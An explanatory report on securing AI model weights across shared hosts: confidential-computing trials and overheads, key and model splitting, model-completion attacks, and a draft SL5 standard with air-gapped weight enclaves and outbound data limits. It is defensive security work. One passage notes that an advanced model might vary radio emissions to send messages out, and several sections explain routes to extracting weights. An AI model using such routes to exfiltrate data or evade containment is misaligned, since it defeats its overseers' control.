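Google DeepMind took that step in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller commercial model whose weights are secret. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, tested it with unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. This test ran on one H100 in Google Cloud, with Intel's TDX protecting the main processor. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content. The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), reports that the evaluator couldn't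 see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

Technical details in *Double Blind Evals* make the second half of that claim less certain. In the ideal version, each side may black out parts of its code, and software checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. But Google's code for running Gemini relied on proprietary functions that the team couldn't replace in time, so no outsider could inspect all of it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the operating system builds, because that requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge all three problems, and AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it.

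So Google was the developer, the host and the verifier. AVERI was still much better protected than if it had used Google's normal interface, where Google would have received its prompts in plain text. But it relied on Google for several things the hardware was supposed to prove. The pilot also provides little evidence about hiding weights from a host, because Gemini's weights never left Google's cloud. A test closer to A's situation would put a secret model on a rival's machines and have someone other than the rival check the attestation.

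### What it costs in speed

The reports on both of these trials put the slowdown from the hardware at under 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, not from measurements in the trials. Independent measurements range from almost no slowdown to more than a third.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two open models on a single H100 with and without confidential mode. With it on, the first piece of an answer took 22% longer to arrive from the smaller model and 28% longer from the larger one. Total output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second (15%) for the smaller model and from 994 to 820 (17.5%) for the larger. The paper reports these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed. Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved software at start-up, was off during the tests, so the machine wasn't fully locked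 down.

Confidential mode slows a GPU more when it has to switch between models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an H100 that kept loading and unloading several models had 45–70% higher throughput without confidential mode, mainly because confidential mode required the machine to encrypt and decrypt each model as it loaded. The slowdown would be greatest for a host that serves many small models from a few accelerators.

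In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that how much confidential computing slows NVIDIA's newer B200 accelerators depends heavily on software. Both work at Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they explain what takes the extra time and publish their bad results.

Confidential mode runs calculations at normal speed but delays data and commands moving between chips. To generate each token, the main processor sends the accelerator many small commands, and confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each. In one test, a step that normally takes 4.5 milliseconds needed about 185 commands, which should add roughly 2.2 milliseconds. The step took 6.8 milliseconds, close to the predicted 6.7. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay.

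A second delay comes from reading back each new token. Normally, the accelerator starts on the next token during the read-back. In confidential mode with standard software, it has to wait, and a single B200 lost 34–39% of its throughput. After Asad and Grunseid moved the read-back to a separate worker process and made related changes, the loss was usually under 1%, but it reached 6.5% in one test with long prompts and answers.

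When a model runs on several accelerators, they also have to encrypt the data they send each other, which adds overhead that better software can't remove. This overhead was small when a 229-billion-parameter model generated answers of about 2,000 tokens, but it rose to 14% for answers of 256 tokens. The accelerators exchange most of their data while processing the prompt, so the resulting delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

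| Test | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, one model | 15–17.5% less output | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100, switching models | 31–41% less output | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| One B200, standard software | 34–39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, modified software | Usually under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, long answers | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
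| Eight B200s, long answers | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | Mostly 10–13% more time | Asad and Grunseid |

If these figures held for B's six-hour training job, it would take about 36 to 47 minutes longer. But B's job runs on 64 machines, and all the B200 tests ran on one. Confidential mode blocks the fast, direct route between accelerators in different machines, so data has to go through the main processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this slows training, or how long attestation and starting the TEE take.

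The gap also matters for large models. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a model with two terabytes of weights needs at least 11 B200s and doesn't fit in a machine with eight. The low single-digit figures are good evidence for models that fit in one machine. The overhead could be considerably higher for the largest models, which developers have most reason to protect.

### Why the accelerator still depends on the main processor

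A needs a TEE on the main processor (the CPU) as well as on the accelerators that do most of a large model's calculations, because the program that loads the model and handles requests runs on the CPU. In the usual design, the CPU's TEE decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again to send to the accelerator. A therefore has to check two attestations and trust two chip makers, such as Intel and NVIDIA.

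The dependence goes beyond loading. A task force is drafting a standard for RAND's Security Level 5, the highest in its scheme, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), points out that on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, which include the B200, both memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the CPU. If an attacker breaks Intel's TEE, the NVIDIA chip can't be relied on to keep A's weights safe by itself. The draft also notes that commercial chip makers don't promise to stop physical attacks, which is a serious gap when H owns the building.

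Older accelerators without their own TEE depend even more on the CPU. H can reserve such an accelerator for the CPU's TEE and block other programs from using it, but the weights travel between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement isn't completely secure.

A safer design would send the key straight to the accelerator. The CPU would only pass along encrypted data, so an attacker would gain nothing by breaking its TEE. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls access to its own memory and its firmware attests to the sequence of tasks it runs.

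Checking the sequence matters because an attacker might combine operations that are each allowed. For example, one approved routine might copy some weights into a work area, and another might send the contents of that area out as an answer. Thiergart and colleagues write in their draft that current products have no mechanism to stop such combinations. Developers could instead restrict the accelerator to a few large routines that have been verified not to leak data, alone or together. This would make the software more complicated, but developers wouldn't have to wait for chip makers. An accelerator that protects itself takes years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to make their demands while manufacturers are still designing the chips.

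## Dividing control so that no party can act alone

A TEE can enforce the rule that A, B and C must all approve each run of their joint model, but only as long as no one extracts the chip's secrets. The partners can instead divide control so that none of them ever has everything it needs to run, copy or retrain the model alone.

Once all three have paid for the training, C could profit by secretly running the model for its own customers or turning it into a rival product. A contract would help A and B only if they found out, but dividing control would prevent C from doing either alone. A thief would also have to break into more than one company, and a government couldn't get the model by compelling only A. The overhead ranges from a few bytes of storage to a slowdown of several thousand times, depending on what the partners divide.

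### Splitting the key

The cheapest option is to encrypt the weights, store the file at H and divide the key among the partners. Adi Shamir published the standard method for dividing a key, secret sharing, in 1979. Its simplest form relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point doesn't.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two partners should be able to recover it. They calculate modulo 17, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 17. They choose a random slope between 0 and 16, say 5, and draw the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. Each partner gets one point on it:

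| Partner | x | 7 + 5x | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 22 | 5 |

To recover the key, A and C pool their shares. The line goes from 12 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 3, a change of −7, which equals 10 modulo 17. The slope is therefore 10 ÷ 2 = 5. The key is the line's value at x = 0, one step back from A's point, so it is 12 − 5 = 7.

On its own, A knows only that the line passes through the point (1, 12). If the key were 0, the slope would be 12, and if the key were 1, the slope would be 11. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so A can learn nothing about the key from its share. More computing power wouldn't help. A real 256-bit key requires a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶ instead of 17, and each share is then about as long as the key. For a threshold of three, the partners use a curve with an x² term, because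 it takes three points to determine such a curve.

If all partners must agree, they can use an even simpler method called additive sharing, which *SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) describes. Every partner except the last gets a random number, and the last gets the number that makes the shares add up to the key, modulo 17. For the key 7, A might get 4 and B might get 9. C would get 11, because 4 + 9 + 11 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17.

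In both examples, whoever makes the shares knows the key. The partners can avoid this by creating the key together. In the encryption scheme that Chen and Khisti use, each party generates its own pair of keys, and the parties add up the public halves to get a common public key that anyone can use to encrypt data. To decrypt the data, each party applies its private key and hands over a partial result, with a little random noise added to protect the private key. Combining the partial results gives the decrypted data without anyone assembling the full private key.

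But once the partners rebuild a divided key to run the model on an ordinary machine, whoever controls that machine can copy the weights, so approving one run can amount to approving every later run. The partners could release their shares only to an attested program in a TEE, but then they would depend on the chip's security again. Secret sharing works best for a stored copy that nobody is using, such as a backup.

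### Computing without assembling the weights

Secure multiparty computation applies the same idea to the weights. The partners split every weight into random-looking shares and calculate with those, so none of them sees the weights. Suppose 7 is now a weight, with the shares 4, 9 and 11, and the model has to multiply it by an input of 3. Each partner multiplies its own share by 3, which gives 12, 10 and 16 modulo 17. These add up to 38, which is 4 modulo 17, and 7 × 3 = 21 is also 4 modulo 17.

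Multiplying a weight by an input is harder if the input is secret too, because the partners have to multiply two numbers that none of them knows. A common solution is to prepare shares of two random numbers and of their product in advance, for example 2, 6 and 12. The partners subtract the first random number from the weight and the second from the input, and reveal only the differences, 5 and −3. Nobody can work out the weight or the input from these differences because the random numbers are secret. The product is then 12 + (5 × 6) + (−3 × 2) + (5 × −3) = 21. No term multiplies two secret numbers, so the partners can calculate each term from their shares. They need new random numbers for each multiplication.

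A language model needs billions of multiplications per token, but the steps between the large matrix multiplications take up most of the time (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026, *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*). These steps, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions, are slow because they require many rounds of messages between the parties.

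Homomorphic encryption avoids most of these messages. The partners would encrypt the weights, H would calculate with the encrypted numbers, and the partners would decrypt only the answer, using a jointly held key like the one in *SECO*. Homomorphic encryption for language models usually uses CKKS, which packs a list of numbers into one encrypted object. Adding or multiplying two such objects adds or multiplies the numbers inside, with a small error. But each object can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the machine has to refresh it. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) notes that this refresh is slow and adds more error.

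Both techniques would give A, B and C almost exactly the rule they want, because nobody could get an answer or complete a training step without the others. In 2018, Martic and colleagues ruled them out for training large models because they were too slow. Each multiplication then took over 24 times as much computation with multiparty computation and over 1,000 times as much with homomorphic encryption, which also took over 1,000 times the space.

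Both have improved a lot since then. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used homomorphic encryption to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. This took 94.5 seconds on one H100 accelerator and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover only reading the prompt, not generating the answer.

This test also protected the prompt rather than the weights. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) describes this as the usual arrangement, in which the server has the weights unencrypted and the user encrypts the prompt. A, B and C would need to encrypt the weights as well, which should be even slower because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes an extra step that multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one doesn't.

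Multiparty computation can hide both, but it is slow. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the PUMA system needed about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours. Smaller models are much faster. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers processed 128 tokens in 3.0 seconds with BERT-large, an older model that analyses text but doesn't write it. The servers exchanged 2.4 gigabytes of data and used up 37 gigabytes of keys prepared for that one run.

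Das and colleagues compared 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had been tested under the same assumptions, so it is hard to say which system is best. The largest model in any of the tests had 13 billion parameters, while leading commercial models have hundreds of billions or more. For a model with about 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues estimate that each token would take minutes to hours of computing and that setup would require terabytes of communication.

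Most of these systems also assume that the parties follow the procedure and only try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. If C might send false numbers on purpose, the partners need stronger but slower protocols. Some of the faster three-party systems also assume that no two parties collude, which is a strong assumption for three companies that do business together. All these figures are for running a model, and retraining one this way would take far longer. For now, A, B and C could use these techniques only for a small model that they seldom run.

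### Splitting the model

Martic and colleagues proposed model splitting because it adds very little computation. Each party holds different layers of the model, unencrypted, and calculates with them at full speed. In their example, Alice has the first layer and Bob has the rest. A training step works like this:

1. Alice runs the input through her layer.
2. She sends the results, called activations, to Bob.
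3. Bob runs them through his layers, compares the model's answer with the correct one and works backwards to find how each of his weights should change.
4. He sends Alice the gradients, which are the numbers she needs to do the same for her layer.
5. Alice works out the changes to her own weights.

To run the model without training it, they need only the forward half. If either party stops, the other can't continue. A, B and C could do the same with three parts.

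The main drawback is the time spent sending data between the parties. In *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024) split Llama 3.1 8B between its owner and two outside servers connected over the internet. Speed fell from 38 tokens per second on one machine to 1.15 when generating 50 tokens. Their system also ran three copies of each outside part to catch wrong results, but comparing those results took less than one of the 44 seconds. Other software has run faster over the internet, generating up to 6 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. A, B and C could avoid most of the delay by putting all three parts in H's building, but then H's administrators could collect all three.

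Splitting also gives only limited protection. The activations can reveal the prompt, and Das and colleagues mention an attack that reconstructs inputs from them. If C has the last layers, it can also save the activations it receives during ordinary runs and use them to retrain those layers. C could then change the model's behaviour without asking the others, who agreed only to the ordinary runs.

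### How hard it is to replace a missing part

A partner with most of the model could also try to rebuild the rest. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the servers can't collude to reconstruct the model as long as one of them is honest, but that considers only copying. The others could put random numbers in place of the missing layers and train until the model works again. Martic and colleagues call this the model completion problem and measure its difficulty as a fraction of the original training:

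**hardness(α) = inf E[C′(ℓα) / C(ℓα)]**

Here ℓα is the target error, C is the number of steps the original training took to reach it, and C′ is the number of steps the attacker needs. E means the average over repeated attempts, and inf means that the attacker uses the fastest available method. α sets how much of the original performance the attacker wants back, from the error of an untrained model at α = 0 to the trained model's best error at α = 1.

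Suppose an untrained model gets every answer wrong and training reduces the error to 40%. At α = 0.8, the attacker has to achieve 80% of that improvement, or an error of 52%. If the original training reached 52% after 50,000 steps and the attacker gets there in 10,000, the hardness is 0.2. A hardness of 0 means that the attacker needs no training to replace the missing part, and 1 means that the attacker needs as much as starting from scratch.

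Martic and colleagues tested two models that classify photographs from the ImageNet collection and three that learn to play games by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. They trained each model, reset one layer or a small block of layers and trained it again. These are the median results for full recovery with the fastest method they tried:

| Model | Missing part | Training needed, as a share of the original |
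|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (photographs) | Any one of seven layers | 39–44% |
| ResNet50 (photographs) | One layer or block | 34–36% |
| A3C (Atari games) | First layer, 0.6% of the weights | 66% |
| A3C (Atari games) | Largest layer, 93% of the weights | 33% |
| Rainbow (Atari games) | One of the first three layers | 70–71% |
| Rainbow, with saved games | One of the first three layers | 39–52% |
| IMPALA (DeepMind Lab tasks) | One layer | 39–51% |

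The A3C results show that the size of a part is a poor guide to how much control it gives. The largest layer has 144 times as many weights as the first layer but took half as long to replace. If A, B and C each took a third of the weights, one partner could end up with a part that the others can replace quickly.

The game-playing models were usually harder to complete because they learn from their own games, and a model with a missing layer plays too badly to produce good ones. When the attacker had saved games from the trained Rainbow model, the training needed to complete it fell from about 70% to between 39% and 52%. A jointly owned language model could have the same problem, since its owners see its answers every day and can save them.

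An attacker who accepts a slightly worse model also needs much less training. At α = 0.8, replacing an AlexNet layer took 8–22% of the steps that the original training had needed to reach the same level, and replacing a ResNet50 layer took 1–8%. ResNet50 has skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers. Today's language models have them too, so restoring one to a useful level may also take fairly little training, but tests on photographs are not enough to establish this.

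All these figures are upper bounds on the hardness, because the formula assumes the fastest possible method and Martic and colleagues tried only two methods on most models and four on A3C. A faster method would lower the figures, and no experiment can rule one out. For example, Martic and colleagues didn't test an attacker with saved activations. If A and C hold the parts on either side of B's, they know from their saved activations what B's part received and what it output, so they could train a replacement to imitate it. That is probably much faster than training from random weights without them.

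In other ways, a real attack might be harder. In the tests, the attacker had all the original training data or the original games, and only one layer or block was missing at a time. If C acted alone, it might lack two thirds of the joint model's layers and much of the data. But even if the 40% figure held, the attack would cost about $31 million for a model like GPT-4, based on the training cost RAND cited. Most thieves couldn't afford that, but a large rival or a government could.

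### Parts that stop fitting together

Ordinary splitting also lets a thief collect the parts over time. Someone who copies A's part in March, B's in May and C's in July has the whole model, unless the partners have retrained it in between. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Unextractable Protocol Models* for open networks, where strangers contribute machines to train and run a model together. An attacker could keep leaving and rejoining such a network under new names until they had seen every part. The researchers' solution is to keep changing the parts so that copies from different times don't fit together, while the model as a whole gives the same answers.

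In a model with only two weights, A's part might multiply the input by 6 and B's part might multiply the result by 5, so the model multiplies by 30. In March, A and B pick the random number 2. A multiplies its weight by 2 and B divides its weight by 2, so the weights become 12 and 2.5. In May, they do the same with the number 3 and get 36 and about 0.83. The model still multiplies by 30 each time. But a thief who combines A's weight from March with B's from May gets a model that multiplies by 12 × 0.83, or about 10.

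A real model uses a random matrix T, a square table of numbers, in place of the single random number. A multiplies the outgoing weights V of its part by T, and B multiplies the incoming weights U of its part by the inverse matrix T⁻¹. T and T⁻¹ cancel out, because V × T × T⁻¹ × U = V × U. A and B then delete T. They apply each new matrix on top of all the earlier ones, so a thief with one part from March and the other from May needs the product of every matrix applied in between to combine them. In Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models tested, each matrix contains more than four million numbers.

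Someone who takes part in a change sees the matrix for that change and could use it to match parts that are one step apart. The network therefore makes newcomers wait two steps before they get a part, which takes one minute if the parts change every 30 seconds.

Long and colleagues report that changing Llama 3.2 1B every 30 seconds made it about 3% slower and used 0.1% more bandwidth and 10% more accelerator memory. The 3% seems inconsistent with their statement that each change takes about 0.05 seconds, which would be less than 0.2% of the time, but either figure is small. The changes made training take 1.6% longer. After 10,000 changes, the model's predictions were almost the same as before. With the less precise number formats that many models use, rounding errors eventually made the model useless unless each machine also kept a more precise copy of its part on disk.

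Das and colleagues also tried to repair a model assembled from mismatched parts, which at first predicted text about as badly as an untrained model. In their tests, restoring it to roughly its original level took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch, and reaching a somewhat higher target took about 80%. These figures are again upper bounds on what an attacker would need, because they tested only ordinary retraining with different settings. They mention that attackers have already recovered weights from systems that protect a model by shuffling it. Those systems differ from this one, but their failure is a good reason to wait until outsiders have tried to attack this one before relying on the 60% figure.

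### The odds of collecting every part

Long and colleagues also calculate how likely an attacker is to collect a matching set. Suppose the model has S = 8 parts and the network keeps R = 10 copies of each. The attacker controls a fraction p = 0.001 of the machines, and the network assigns machines at random at every step. The attacker stays for T = 100 steps, or 50 minutes at 30 seconds per step.

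If the parts never change, the attacker can collect them in any order. The chance of seeing a given part at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The chance of seeing all eight in less than an hour is therefore 0.63⁸, or about 2.6%. After 1,000 steps, a little over eight hours, the attacker almost certainly has the whole model, so splitting alone offers no useful protection here.

If the parts change at every step, the attacker has to see all eight within three consecutive steps, because only neighbouring steps can be matched. The chance of seeing a given part in that time is about 3 × p × R = 0.03, so the chance for all eight is 0.03⁸. There are T − 2 = 98 such periods in 100 steps:

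**98 × 0.03⁸ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 6 in 100 billion**

Even over a year, the chance would be under one in a million. But it rises quickly with the attacker's share of the machines. With 1%, the same method gives a chance of about 0.2% in 50 minutes and 6% in a day. With 5%, the attacker almost certainly succeeds within 50 minutes. Long and colleagues assume that any group of attackers has far fewer machines than the model needs, so their guarantee doesn't cover a large coalition.

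Long and colleagues work at Pluralis Research, which builds such networks and can make money from them only if they are secure. They simulated the system on single machines, using a model with about 1.5 billion parameters for their largest training test and one with about 1 billion for the repair test. The company has also trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over a public network, which showed that split training works at that size but did not show that the changing parts stop theft.

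The odds also don't apply to A, B and C, who might each have a third of the machines and always hold the same part. They would gain protection against a thief who breaks into one company in March and another in May. They would also have to watch for an attack described by Long and colleagues, in which an attacker who sees the activations from the same input at two different times can calculate the missing matrix with ordinary algebra. This is difficult to arrange in a large network with random assignments, but any of the three partners can send the same prompts twice.

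### When a partner refuses

A rule that requires everyone's consent also lets anyone block the model. C might go bankrupt, lose its key or receive a court order. It might also refuse on purpose and demand a larger share of the income, which is a strong threat once the others have paid for the training. The partners can reduce this risk with a lower threshold, but that makes collusion easier:

| Rule | Who can run the model | Who can block it | If one partner disappears |
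|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | Any two partners | Any two partners | The others can continue |
| 3-of-3 | All three together | Any one partner | Nobody can run it |

With a 2-of-3 rule, A and B can shut C out of a model it helped pay for. If the model leaks, the rule also doesn't show which two partners sold their shares.

How the partners can recover from a deadlock depends on whether they split only the key or the model itself. If they split only the key and C loses its share under a 3-of-3 rule, the encrypted weights are permanently unusable unless someone kept a backup. If they split the model, A and B can retrain C's part. Making model completion harder protects against theft, but it also makes a missing part harder for the honest partners to replace.

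The partners could also store each part twice, with parts 1 and 2 at A, parts 2 and 3 at B, and parts 3 and 1 at C. Any two partners would then have the whole model, and no partner would have it alone. But each partner would be missing only one part instead of two, which would make it easier to complete the model in secret.

The partners may also want different rules for different actions, such as two approvals to run the model and three to retrain it. A divided key can't enforce such rules, because decrypted weights can be used for either action. With multiparty computation or model splitting, each partner takes part in every step, so a partner can agree to run the model but refuse to train it. With splitting, however, the partner holding the last layers could retrain them even if the others refused.

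It may be impossible to stop a model that runs on a large network. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main new risk of such networks. The model keeps running as long as enough machines stay connected, and their owners have a financial reason to stay. Outsiders might be able to ruin a training run by joining and sending bad updates, but only if the network checks contributions poorly. Long still believes that such networks would reduce the overall risk from AI, because the training methods would be public and many people would share control. He offers arguments for this but no evidence, and public methods don't help much if a dangerous model is already running.

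A, B and C face the same choice on a smaller scale. If A discovers that the joint model helps people build weapons, A can stop the model alone under a 3-of-3 rule but has to persuade B or C under a 2-of-3 rule.

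## Keeping each developer's weights on separate machines

When A, B and C share H's machines, a spy can try to steal A's weights through H, B or C. H's administrators and technicians can reach the machines, and B and C run programs close to A's. RAND (2024) put the chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software around a model at under 20% for an amateur and over 80% for the most capable states. Every co-tenant and every employee of the host therefore gives a state another possible route to A's weights.

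A calculation with invented numbers shows how the risk grows with the number of insiders. Suppose a state has a 0.5% chance of recruiting, blackmailing or hacking any given insider, and one insider is enough. If 20 people at A can reach the weights, the state has about a 10% chance of success (1 − 0.995²⁰). If H adds 80 people of its own, the chance rises to 39%. Co-tenants' staff raise it further, although they would also have to break through the barriers between tenants.

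A can avoid most of this by running its most sensitive weights only on machines that no other developer uses and that only its own vetted staff can reach. The draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5) by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) describes such a system in detail. It is written as additions to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, and so far covers only measures that take years to prepare.

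### The attacker and the isolated network

Thiergart and colleagues picture a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their expertise is ahead of the public state of the art, and they can use access their government has built up over decades.

The design is mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company is expected to profit more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could more easily accept an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. The design would be much less suitable for a model with millions of customers.

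The network can cover several sites, joined by encrypted links. Each link uses two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. All the equipment sits in Red Zones, which are rooms built to US standards for handling classified information. These rooms have no windows or wireless devices, and people enter through two interlocking doors, which stop anyone from following someone else in.

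Inside this network, the weights are kept in a smaller area with stricter security, called the Weight Enclave. All work that needs direct access to the weights happens there, including training, running the model and studying its inner workings. Shielded racks cut the machines' radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power, because a spy might reconstruct data from those emissions, or an advanced model might deliberately vary them to send messages.

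Each Weight Enclave must fit in one building. A company can have several but may not connect them directly by network. Thiergart and colleagues also call the enclaves air-gapped, although code and requests can enter and answers can leave through a controlled boundary.

Only code that someone has tested and signed may run in an enclave, and the accelerators check the signatures themselves. Engineers can't run commands interactively there. When a model writes and runs its own research experiments, it does so in confined environments outside the enclave, where unreviewed code can't access the weights. Current chips don't fully support this design, partly because NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depend on the main processor for their protection.

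### A narrow way out

The most unusual measure is a limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should hold even if an intruder secretly controls the software inside. This works because weights are far larger than the answers a model normally sends out.

A model with 1 trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it at 1 megabit per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of the limit among their open questions, so the speeds below are only examples. The last column assumes that a token takes up four bytes as text.

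| Outbound limit | Time to copy the weights | Tokens per second for legitimate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobits per second | About 25 years | About 310 |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days | About 31,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours | About 3.1 million |
| 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes | About 310 million |

A limit of 1 megabit per second would leave plenty of room for a company's own researchers, but stealing the full copy would take 93 days, which is not long for an attacker prepared to work for years. Stealing a less precise copy, at half a byte per parameter, would take only 46 days. To stretch the theft of the full copy to three years, the limit would have to be about 85 kilobits per second, which allows about 2,600 tokens per second.

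Companies can make better use of a low limit on outgoing data by sending less. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or sending only the plan of an experiment and having a less capable model carry it out. If a model's useful output were nearly as large as its weights, the limit wouldn't work and the company would need other protections.

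The limit also does little to protect small secrets. A 256-bit key gets through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about a quarter of a millisecond, and that key would be enough for a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out either, since a trillion bytes fit on one portable drive. Rivals could also still train an imitation on the model's legitimate answers.

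### Two people for every sensitive step

Because someone could walk out with a drive, the draft also has rules for staff. Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a supplier's technician, must have an escort from the highest level at all times, and someone must log everything they do.

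A similar rule, called dual authorisation, applies to commands. The company decides which actions need two people's approval, focusing on those that involve the weights or the keys protecting them. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian from the highest level. The company can enforce the rule by dividing a key between the two approvers, much as A, B and C could divide theirs, or with software that waits for both approvals.

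With the invented numbers above, dual authorisation cuts the state's chance from about 10% to under 0.5%, since the state needs two of A's 20 insiders instead of one. The real gain would be smaller, because someone the state has already recruited can help it find a second person. NIST therefore advises organisations to consider rotating the duty, so that two colluding employees can't count on working together.

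Dual authorisation protects A against a disloyal employee but doesn't protect B against A, because two custodians who both work for A may well approve what A's management tells them to. For a jointly owned model, the partners would need custodians from different companies, which the draft doesn't require.

Applicants at every level fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews applicants and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the highest level also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. But a private company can't look into government files. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and leave open whether SL5 is possible without the government's help.

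The rules on access records are less extensive. Besides keeping the log of escorted visitors, companies must continually check the attestations from their accelerators and record the results in a tamper-evident log. They should also track how much data leaves the enclave. NIST's catalogue has a family of controls for audit records, but the draft adds nothing to it yet, and none of the draft's logging rules gives an outside party the right to see a log.

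Separate machines still make attribution easier, because fewer people could have been responsible. If someone opens A's weights in an enclave that B, C and H can't enter on their own, the suspects are A's staff, an escorted visitor or an intruder. But A keeps all the evidence of its own actions, which is a drawback for a partner or customer.

### What several developers could still share

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for a single organisation's network and don't discuss rival developers on one site. Their rules nevertheless imply which things A, B and C could share and which they couldn't. The answers in this table are inferences from those rules:

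| | Could A, B and C share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Land, fence and outer guards | Yes | They are outside the Red Zones |
| Power and cooling | Perhaps | They could carry signals or failures from one developer to another |
| Suppliers and inspections | Yes | Joint inspections cost less, but one compromised supplier would endanger all three |
| Less capable models | Yes, on ordinary shared machines | Their theft would do less harm |
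| Accelerators and network in a Weight Enclave | No | A co-tenant would be inside the last barrier |
| Custodians | No | One recruited custodian could help a spy reach all three developers' weights |
| Keys for signing code and decrypting weights | No | Whoever controls them can get around the other rules |

The outbound limit is another reason not to share an enclave. If A, B and C each need 1 megabit per second to send answers, their shared connection must allow 3 megabits per second. An intruder who took over the whole connection could then copy out a trillion-parameter model in 31 days instead of 93.

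H could still own the building and supply the power, but only as a landlord. If one of A's accelerators failed, one of A's custodians would have to escort H's technician inside. Renting a whole site, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, doesn't by itself keep the host's staff away from the machines.

Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and the answer affects how close together A, B and C could be. If a separate rack is enough, the three could be side by side in one hall. If each needs a building, they could share little more than the land and the power supply. Another listed open question is how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share.

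A shared site would probably also need an outside inspector to check each developer's zone. Under the draft, a company's own security chief certifies its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives meaningful assurance. B would have even less reason than the public to accept A's own certification.

The jointly owned model fits this system badly. The partners could put it in a fourth enclave with custodians from all three companies. They couldn't easily split it between their own enclaves, because the parts would have to exchange activations over the narrow connection. If each token required 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, a connection of 1 megabit per second could carry the activations for fewer than eight tokens per second. The draft also prohibits direct connections between enclaves at different sites.

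### Cost, idle machines and years of preparation

The most obvious objection to separate machines is that they stand idle when their owner has no work for them. A, B and C now share 1,024 accelerators. If they divided these equally, each would get 341, too few for B's 512-accelerator job. Giving each of them 512 would take 1,536 accelerators, 50% more than they have now. They could reduce the waste by keeping only their best models on separate machines and sharing the remaining machines.

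Nobody seems to have a good public estimate of the total cost, and the draft contains no cost figures. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a small pilot to find out what advanced security for running models would cost and whether it is feasible. Without cost figures, it is hard to judge whether SL5 would add a few per cent to the price of a data centre or double it.

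Security can also slow research. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's security, said it would be necessary to isolate systems, control suppliers more tightly and restrict staff access, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The article adds that these measures could delay improvements to models. If only one company adopted them, it would risk falling behind its rivals.

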